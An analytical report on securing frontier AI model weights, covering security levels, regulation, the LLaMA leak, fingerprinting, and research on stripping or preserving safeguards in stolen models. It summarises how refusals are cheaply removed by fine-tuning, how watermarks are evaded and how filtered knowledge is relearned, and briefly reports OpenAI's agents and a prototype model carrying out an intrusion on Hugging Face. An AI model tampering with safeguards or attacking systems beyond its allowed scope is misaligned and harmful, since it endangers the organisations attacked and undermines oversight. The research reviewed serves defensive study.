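Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a state's highest-priority operations. He proposed that the US government first fund small pilot sites that run finished models, then build full-scale secure data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories. Other agencies would develop safer software and chips, map supply chains and share intelligence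 about threats.

He says this would give the country the option to protect a strategically important model quickly without applying the strictest rules to every model today. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, sees similar urgency. It warns in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI has automated much of AI research.

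Sceptics doubt that even this effort would be enough. While a model is in use, its weights must be readable somewhere and people must maintain the machines, and a state can spend years looking for one mistake. Even perfectly enforced security rules would not stop an attacker who used a route the rules overlooked. Companies may also find the strictest measures too burdensome and adopt cheaper substitutes that they call equivalent.

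Repeated attempts increase the risk. A defence with an 85% chance of stopping each top-priority operation would have about a 39% chance of failing to stop at least one of three independent attempts.

This is a strong reason not to treat SL5 as a guarantee, and some of the experts RAND interviewed shared the doubt. It is a much weaker reason not to build the facilities, because many of the same chips, buildings and vetting programmes would also help stop OC4 operations, which states mount far more often than top-priority ones. A developer could also keep its most dangerous models off the public internet, which would give a state fewer routes to try.

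### What the law requires

The EU regulates the security of the most capable models directly. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet this duty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the code requires extensive cybersecurity measures. A company that signs the code's security chapter must state which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders, outsiders not working for a state, and any others it should expect given what its models can do. The measures cover access to the model weights, the interfaces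 around them, insider threats and security testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to its models.

The code exempts a model from the security measures if a more capable open-weight model is available, since a thief would then gain little from stealing it.

California and New York rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against theft and tampering by outsiders or staff. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and applies from January 2027.

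| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developers, defined in much the same way |
| What they must protect | The model and its physical infrastructure | Unpublished weights, as described in the developer's own framework | As in California |
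| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The attorney general enforces the law, and the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services, with enforcement by the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

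The EU's penalty could be hundreds of times larger. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. But the AI Office has to show that the company's security was not adequate, and there is plenty of room to argue about what "adequate" means. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt whether governments have the technical staff and money to oversee the companies effectively.

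In California the question is usually simpler, because a company must do what its own framework promises. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, for example by keeping its framework vague instead of committing to stop a named class of attacker. OpenAI uses a single framework for both SB 53 and the EU code.

SB 53's reporting rules also have a gap, because unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If weights were stolen and taken abroad but no one was hurt, the developer might have no duty under this provision to tell the state. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as an incident. Signatories to the EU code are already expected to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including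 the exfiltration of weights, within five days. Wider reporting duties would provide better evidence of how often thefts happen.

Unlike these laws, the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. No regulator can fine a company for breaking it, though the company may be embarrassed.

None of these three laws expressly requires a developer to withstand attacks by a state, which takes at least SL4 on RAND's scale. In 2025, DeepMind promised SL2, two levels lower, for models that could help cause mass casualties. Anthropic aims to resist non-state attackers, which is closer to SL3, but it makes an exception for sophisticated insiders, who are among the people SL3 is meant to stop.

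The AI Office could narrow the gap without a new law. Companies that follow the code must already consider every attacker they should expect, and the developer of a model as capable as Astra should expect attacks from states.

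## What can still be done once a copy is out?

The best public evidence on what a developer can do after a model is stolen comes from the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA. Nobody broke in, but Meta then faced the same problem as the victim of a theft.

### How LLaMA spread

LLaMA was a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta offered it on 24 February 2023 to researchers who requested access and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to switch off.

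gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user who had the smallest version running by 4 March. Other people put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta began asking for their removal. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive had shared a notice of one such request. Meta did not give up on sharing its research, as Guzman (2023) noted in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research*.

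On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project that it accused of hosting LLaMA or helping people download it. Meta believed that most of the versions other users had copied from the project also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects. The takedown could not remove copies of LLaMA on BitTorrent or on people's own disks.

Deletion has to be almost perfect to work. Suppose 403 people each have a copy, and each has a 99% chance of deleting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99⁴⁰³, or less than 2%. If even one copy survives and the number of copies doubles every day, there will be more than 400 again within nine days.

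### What each remedy restores

Replacing passwords and keys can prevent a second theft by the same route, but it does nothing about the copy already taken.

A legal takedown notice removes copies from websites that comply with it. This makes the model harder to find and warns businesses that they have no right to use it. A company that wants to sell a product openly has reason to comply, but a criminal who keeps the file on a private computer can ignore the notice.

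Asking recipients to delete their copies works only if they are honest and nobody has taken the data from them first. Notion, for example, deleted its files from Fireworks after the intruders had been inside. An audit also cannot prove that no other copy remains.

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular information. A hospital might use it after discovering that its model can repeat a patient's record. This protects the patient from future users of the hospital's model, but a stolen copy still contains the record.

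Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on who holds the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could restore the earlier version for customers because the model ran on its own servers. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

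### What a fingerprint can prove

A fingerprint is a feature that lets an owner recognise its model when someone else has it. The owner can add a fingerprint, called a watermark, by training the model to give an unusual response to a secret question or by making small changes to its weights. Other watermarks mark the text as the model generates it, but someone who controls the model can switch that step off.

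Even without a watermark, researchers can compare the weights of two models and calculate whether the models are likely to have been trained independently. Casper and colleagues report that a single comparison takes little computing power, but that charting the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. An owner looking for one stolen model needs only one comparison for each model on the site.

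If the owner checks a million models for copies of its own, using a test that wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will accuse about 100 innocent developers unless it investigates further. The thief may also disguise the model by merging it with another or by training a new model on its answers. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which some watermarks became undetectable after common changes such as compression and fine-tuning.

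The owner could use a reliable match as evidence in court or to persuade a website to remove the model. The forensic watermark that Brown and colleagues tested could also show which server the copy leaked from. But the owner has to find the model before testing it, and cannot test stolen weights that a state runs inside a closed building.

### How cheaply people remove refusals

If the owner cannot get the copy back, the model's safeguards may not limit the harm much. Only those trained into the model are copied with the weights, and its refusals are easy to undo.

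CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the word "abliterated", a label for models altered to remove their refusals. That number probably includes many versions of the same few models, and not everyone who downloads them means harm. Refusals can also hinder defenders, as happened at Hugging Face when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents. Still, a person with no technical training can download a model that someone else has already altered.

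In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, most of them small, and scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A high score meant the model complied and gave a specific, convincing answer. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

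Every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. Some had little protection to begin with, such as one Mistral model that scored 0.64 before any tampering. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test, where a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 0.93. Fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened refusals, so a company can accidentally damage a model's safeguards while adapting the model for its own work.

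The requirement that the model stay capable matters because, without it, one attack produced a model that looked very harmful but whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to help with anything but be too incompetent to do so. Even a high harmfulness score under this requirement doesn't prove that the model's answers would work, because nobody tried to carry them out.

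Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Training meant to survive tampering

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that a thief cannot easily remove. An early method called TAR simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model's weights so that the attacks fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the protection survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.

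Later tests were less encouraging. Hossain and colleagues attacked a version of Llama that TAR's developers had published. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the same model without TAR. But even before the attacks, the protected model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the ordinary version scored 45%. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. Few people would choose to use a model that had lost so much ability.

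Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves, including TAR, and applied each to three models. Four of them, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected model's score, on the two models where the paper compares them. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, but those models were still easy to turn to harmful uses. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

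Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used few steps and mostly harmless examples. After this attack, one model's score was 0.56 with Booster's default settings and 0.07 with tuned settings. Methods like this may be worth using against accidental damage, but they failed against the full attack, and a thief has no reason to choose the weaker one.

Casper and colleagues write that developers often report that a defence survives thousands of examples or more, but the best result Casper's team found in tests by other researchers was several hundred steps. Developers have to guess what attackers will do, while attackers can study the finished defence and try again as often as they like. Even a defence that lasts for thousands of steps may add only minutes of work and tens of dollars to an attack.

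Few developers report working on the problem. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025, one from each organisation. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned training against tampering. Only OpenAI reported testing what happened when someone fine-tuned its model, gpt-oss, for harm. The other developers may have done more than they reported.

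Another approach is to make the copy unusable without something the thief lacks. A developer could tie the model to particular secure chips, or encrypt it so that it accepts only requests the developer has also encrypted. Casper and colleagues doubt that either method would be practical outside niche uses. Current systems for running encrypted models handle tens of millions of parameters, while a frontier model may have a trillion.

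### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a stolen model's refusals does not by itself give the thief knowledge that the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is a longer-lasting safeguard. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, leaving documents related to biological threats out of the training data.

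Their filter began with a list of suspicious terms. In one version, the researchers removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was about 8% of the main training collection. In another, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the excluded subjects. On questions about those subjects without a list of answers to compare, they did no better than chance.

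The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biological text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, while safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles was enough to undo those later safeguards, but the filtered models still lacked the missing knowledge afterward.

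This is the best result so far for a safeguard that remains in the copy, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $136 if each chip rented for $4 an hour. At that price, an attacker in RAND's lowest class could pay for seven such runs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands more.

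The researchers think an attacker would find good training data harder to get than computing power. The data they used came from a research collection that, with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create. The collection covers relatively harmless subjects that stand in for dangerous ones, and an attacker would need experts to assemble more dangerous material. Getting the data would be much easier for an attacker who had an expert's help or data stolen from a laboratory.

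The filtered models also did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An attacker could therefore give the model a scientific paper, or connect it to a search engine, instead of retraining it. A technique called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, made the models worse at using such passages. But fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt defeated every defence in the study.

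How much this matters depends on the attacker. If the answer is easy to find online, someone who can search for it gains little from the model. But a beginner may not know what to search for or how to combine several papers, and a model could help with both. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model searches less effectively when it lacks knowledge of the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing false information about biological threats into the training data. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects, possibly by making the models better at guessing answers in biology tests.

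Leaving data out of training seems to work better for specialised knowledge than for behaviour. A model needs particular facts to solve a virology problem, but it can learn to be abusive from almost any large collection of text. The method may also suit biology better than computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It can fail even in biology. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which a form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, although they suspect that the filter's details matter.

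Casper co-wrote all three of these papers, so they are not fully independent. Still, their conclusions do not simply favour one method, and *TamperBench* and *Deep Ignorance* come with public code that others can use to check the results.

### What Evo 2 could relearn

The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, also left out viruses that can infect human cells, and the model did worse on those viruses as a result, as Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) explain in *The time window before biological AI spreads*. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that the developers of ESM3-open, a model of proteins, removed viral data from its training set, and that the AlphaFold 3 website refuses predictions for certain viral proteins. Leaving data out of training also limits copies of a model, while the website's rule applies only to people using the website.

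*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how long that limit would last by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on viral sequences from a public database.

| What they tested | Computing used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the DNA of a species after training on its close relatives (same genus) | 0.72 GPU-hours | As good as on harmless DNA from the original training set |
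| Predicting the DNA of a whole genus after training on others in the same family | Up to 2,000 steps | About 20% less uncertainty in one family, no significant change in the other |
| Ranking the effects of mutations in human viruses | 28.9 GPU-hours | Average correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 |

At $4 an hour, the first result would cost about $3 and the last about $116. Leaving out one species therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who has data on its relatives. Larger evolutionary gaps were harder to bridge, which supports the Biosecurity Data Levels' premise that a model needs closely related data.

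The result on mutations needs more caution because a correlation of 0.164 is still weak. A model that ranked every mutation correctly would score 1. Evo 2's score was close to that of ESM 2, an older model whose developers had not excluded these viruses, so fine-tuning removed most of Evo 2's disadvantage but did not make it a good predictor. Wei and colleagues also found useful signals inside Evo 2 without fine-tuning it, which suggests that it had learned something about the missing viruses from other organisms. None of these tests showed that the model could design a working virus.

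The attacks on Evo 2 and on the filtered language models used similar amounts of computing, but the tests differed too much to compare their results directly. In both cases, how long the safeguard lasts depends on whether the attacker can get the missing data. Evo 2's developers left out sequences that anyone can download, so an attacker can easily put them back. Filtering would protect more if the omitted data were hard to obtain, for example if their owner kept them in a secure research environment.

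Developers have to decide before training whether to leave dangerous material out of the data, and they may not want to exclude it. A company that sells a model to virologists or security researchers needs to train it on that material, and a stolen copy will include everything the model learned from it.

### What still limits a thief

Even when no safeguards are left, a thief still has to run the model and find a use for it. The judgements in the table are rough because no one has measured how these obstacles affect real thieves.

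| Obstacle | Whom it can stop | Whom it mostly can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Hobbyists who want to run a very large model for weeks | Criminal syndicates and states, though a shortage of chips limits how much they can run |
| Skill | Amateurs who have to prepare the model themselves | Anyone who can hire an engineer or download a prepared version |
| Missing software or weights | Lone thieves | Organised groups with time to rebuild what is missing |
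| Ageing | Competitors who want to be ahead of the market | Attackers whose targets are still vulnerable |

The smallest LLaMA ran in about 22 GB of graphics memory, so it fitted on a high-end gaming card. The 2 TB model from the earlier examples would need 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each, or seven with the fourfold compression developers already use. At $4 an hour per chip, a hobbyist with $1,000 could run the compressed model for about 35 hours, and a syndicate with $1 million could run it for years.

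A cloud company may notice a thief who rents its chips to run a stolen model. The company can ask for identification and look for unusual use, but the thief may use a stolen account. If the thief uses confidential computing, which protects honest customers' weights, it will also hide the stolen weights from the company.

The need for technical skill limits misuse most while few people have the copy. A thief who keeps a stolen model private must get it running and remove its refusals alone, or find someone trustworthy to help. After a public leak like LLaMA's, one capable person can do this work and publish the result for everyone else. Acting on the model's answers may also take skill. A person with no laboratory experience may be unable to make a dangerous substance even with good instructions, but using a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself takes much less skill.

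A thief may also lack some of the software that the weights don't include, such as the programs that spread the work across many chips or the tools that let an agent browse the web and run code. A lone thief might be unable to replace it, but a team of engineers can, and much of this software is publicly available for open-weight models. Missing pieces of the weights are a more serious problem for a thief. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts of small models, but researchers do not yet know how the effort required grows with the size of the model or of the missing part.

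As a stolen model ages, the advantage of having it shrinks more than the harm it can do. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a company that steals a model to get ahead of its competitors may soon be able to download something just as good. But if a model already gives a terrorist useful advice, that advice stays just as dangerous when a better model comes out.

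Old weights can also become more useful, because a thief can keep the file and apply better methods as researchers publish them. Casper and colleagues note that small amounts of fine-tuning, or more time to reason, can raise a model well above its advertised ability. Meanwhile, defenders can reduce the threat by fixing the software flaws the model can find, but only if their users install the updates.

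## How much time does security buy, and what does it cost?

Nobody can recall a stolen model, so security is useful mainly until an attacker has a copy. How long that takes depends on how many organisations hold equivalent models, how well the least careful of them guards its copy, and how soon another developer publishes a model with the same capabilities.

### The weakest holder

A thief needs only one copy and can take it from whichever holder is easiest to rob. Suppose that *k* organisations hold equivalent models and that each would suffer *r* leaks a year on average. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one within *T* years is

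1 − exp(−*krT*),

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. At *r* = 0.05, or one leak every 20 years, a single holder has a 9.5% chance of a leak within two years. Five holders have a 39% chance between them. These rates are illustrative, because nobody can estimate the real ones from a public record that contains no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

Companies won't all be equally careful. When their rates differ, the sum of the rates replaces *kr*. Suppose four companies each have a rate of 0.01 and a fifth has a rate of 0.20. The chance of a leak within two years is then 38%. Making theft from the four careful companies' own servers impossible would lower it only to 33%, while cutting the fifth company's rate to 0.05 would lower it to 16%. Better security at the worst-protected company therefore reduces the risk most, although the other four have little control over it.

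The leaks may not be independent, since several companies could share flawed software or a supplier. If all five equally careful companies always leaked together, the chance of at least one leak would be 9.5%, the same as for a single company. The true figure would probably be between 9.5% and 39%.

### Lawful release sets the limit

Guarding a model does little good once anyone can download an open-weight model that is equally capable, which is why the EU's code of practice drops its security measures in that case. If such a model appears after *L* years, the expected protected time is

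(1 − exp(−*krL*)) / (*kr*).

This is the average time until the first leak or the open release, whichever comes first. It is the integral, from *t* = 0 to *L*, of exp(−*krt*), the chance that no leak has happened by time *t*.

For five holders at the earlier rate, *kr* is 0.25. If an equally capable open model appears after four months, protection lasts about 3.8 months on average. If it appears after three years, protection lasts about 2.1 years. The table gives the expected protected time in months for other leak rates.

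| Holders and yearly leak rate | *L* = 4 months | *L* = 7 months | *L* = 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder, 0.05 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 33 |
| Five holders, 0.05 each | 3.8 | 6.5 | 25 |
| Five holders, 0.2 each | 3.4 | 5.3 | 11 |
| Five holders, 0.6 each | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4 |

No level of security extends protection past *L*. For the five holders in the second row, halving the leak rate adds about two days if *L* is four months, but nearly five months if *L* is three years. Security is still worth having when *L* is short, because the careless holders in the last row lose more than a third of the four months. But once every holder has reached a decent standard, the most expensive measures add little time unless *L* is long.

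The formula treats any leak as the end of protection. That is too pessimistic if a state steals a model and keeps it secret, because criminals still have to wait for the open release. A government that fears a particular rival may also think that keeping the model from that rival for a few months is worth far more than the table suggests.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index, which combines many tests into one score, was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag on cyber tasks alone at four to seven months. The other estimates below are Epoch AI's, two of them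 from its collection *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

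The two cyber estimates for 2026 don't show that the lag grew between July and October, because the organisations used different tests and looked at different open models.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long attacks on simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than the first used short tasks.

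### Why an average can mislead

An average lag may be a poor guide to the lag in a specific dangerous ability. *GLM-5.3*, the next Z.ai model, is an example. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the company's own results for finding software flaws and building working attacks on them.

| Model | Finding flaws (CyberGym) | Building attacks (ExploitBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 84.5% | 54.4% |
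| GLM-5.2 (open) | Not given | 24.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 83.6% | 76.5% |

On these figures, the open model had no lag in finding flaws but was well behind in exploiting them. The gap in exploitation could close quickly, because GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score in about two months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3, another leading open model, was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the newest closed models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

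Model abilities also improve in jumps. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps it has seen, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat them. The estimate also doesn't support any conclusion about biology, where a developer may have left the relevant data out of training. Even for one model, the lag can depend on the subject. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to a closed model from December 2025 overall, but to one from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

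Tests can distort the average gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. But some private testers run open models through outside companies whose setups may make the models perform worse, which would exaggerate the gap.

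Finally, a lag is usually counted from the closed model's release, but the model's weights need protection as soon as they exist. A developer that keeps a model in-house for three months before release has to guard it for three months longer than the published lag suggests.

### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before a dangerous ability becomes widespread. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), her essay, argues that governments should use this period to prepare for the ability, because they can only delay its spread.

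Toner distinguishes between policies that target the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time, and policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid. The first developer to reach a given capability may need an enormous computing cluster, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards caught up with frontier performance within a year.

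A government trying to contain a fixed level of capability would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, restricting people's freedom more and more. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

Her alternative is to start preparing as soon as experts can clearly see a capability coming. For cyberattacks, governments could help critical infrastructure operators rework their defences, and developers could build the best models into widely used security software. For biological threats, she suggests stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA and investing in broadly effective vaccines. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), also called for more work on adaptation to complement restrictions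 on what models can do.

The buffer can be longer than *L* because it starts when an ability is forecast. Suppose testers recognise six months in advance that closed models will gain an ability, and open models gain it four months after closed models do. Society then has ten months to prepare, of which good forecasting adds the first six and good security preserves the last four.

### Do defenders use the time?

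A few extra months help only if defenders can use them. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. After four months, 25% are still vulnerable, and after seven months, only 9% are. If repairing half of the remaining systems takes a year instead, as it might in underfunded hospitals, 79% are still vulnerable after four months and 67% after seven. The three extra months help in both cases, but they leave most of the slowly repaired systems vulnerable.

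The history of automated tools for finding software flaws is somewhat encouraging. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that programs that find these flaws automatically, far faster than people can, have been free to download for years. Defenders adopted them widely and had better access than attackers to the systems they were testing. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

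They think governments have so far prepared poorly. Making society more resilient takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US federal government finds hard to organise. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because the executive branch can often act alone. A government may then treat the restriction as the solution and fail to use the extra time to prepare.

Even a prompt fix may reach users too late. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received them. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Software makers could reduce the danger by shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

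Defences against biological attacks may take much longer to prepare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years, even with an effort like the US programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. If he is right, four to seven months would allow officials to tighten checks on DNA orders but not to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. Security would then have to protect a model for years to be of much use, and this would buy the time needed only if nobody published an equivalent model.

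### Does somebody release the ability anyway?

The length of *L* depends on when the first capable developer is willing to publish, so one company's decision can end the protection for everyone. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 came close to such a case. In August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access in the meantime. By October, Epoch AI ranked it the top open-weight model for cyber tasks.

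The delay shows that an open-weight developer may be willing to give defenders a head start. But the delay was short, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over the model's use afterwards. Z.ai had also deliberately trained the model to find flaws, although its *GLM-5.3* page reports that the model's cyber ability grew faster than expected.

All of the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training on the same base model. Toner warned that new techniques might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, and this result is evidence that such a gain is possible. Someone else with the published weights, enough computing power and a similar training method might achieve it without waiting for another release. Forecasts based only on what today's open models can do could overestimate the time left.

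Some dangerous abilities may not become public soon. GLM-5.3 did lag at building attacks, and open-weight developers could leave out dangerous biological data or decide not to publish their models. Amodei also argues that distillation and smuggled chips help Chinese developers stay within a few months of American ones. If he is right, stopping distillation and chip smuggling would lengthen *L*, which guarding the weights cannot do. But it is uncertain how much distillation contributes to Chinese models.

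### Slower research

Strict security can slow research through approvals, compartments and isolated networks, but there is little hard evidence of how much. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted an unreleased prototype that had taken part in the attack, and cut off its researchers' access to it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, suggests that this may have slowed or stopped research in that area. But OpenAI was reacting to what the model had done, so the case provides little evidence of how much everyday protection against theft slows research.

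A small slowdown could still matter in a close race. If security made research 10% slower, three years of work would take 40 months, and the extra four months equal the average lead over open models in Epoch AI's May estimate. If only the closed developers slowed down, *L* might also shrink, because open developers would have less to catch up on. If everyone slowed down equally, no company would lose its lead, and defenders would gain time.

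### When defenders can't get help

Hugging Face ran into a different drawback in July 2026, when closed models refused much of its work investigating the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. It turned to an open model, GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. The analysis took hours, and the company thinks it would normally have taken days. Neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company.

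This partly supports the case for open models. The refusals came from safeguards on the models' behaviour, not from security around their weights. A developer could guard its weights closely and still give verified investigators a less restricted version. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models. Registration is little help to an unregistered company that discovers an attack on a Saturday night, but companies can register in advance, just as they can prepare an open model.

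Confidentiality is harder to arrange, because a victim company that uses a closed model normally has to send its logs, and any passwords in them, to the developer's servers. Confidential computing could keep the developer from reading them, but it has its own weaknesses. Running an open model on the company's own hardware avoids the problem.

GLM-5.2 was also available to criminals, and AISI found that the model's safeguards barely hindered cyber tests. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Attackers and defenders benefit equally from the low price, so we can't tell from this case which side gains more from open release. Hugging Face doesn't see its experience as an argument against safeguards on closed models.

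This investigation suggests that defenders may not always need the best model. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier and was still good enough for the work. A developer could therefore keep its newest model closed without leaving investigators helpless, as long as they can run an older or less capable model on their own machines.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The release of Kimi K3 turned these questions into a public dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Chinese model nearly matched the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration considered action against open models. On 24 July, companies led by the chip maker Nvidia responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic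 faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and many more later. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic the only frontier developer that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The letter concedes that nobody can withdraw published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still argues against banning open models, because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and because outside researchers can examine an open model and improve its safeguards. Relying only on closed models is also risky, since intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't see. If a few companies control all the advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure, and customers have little choice.

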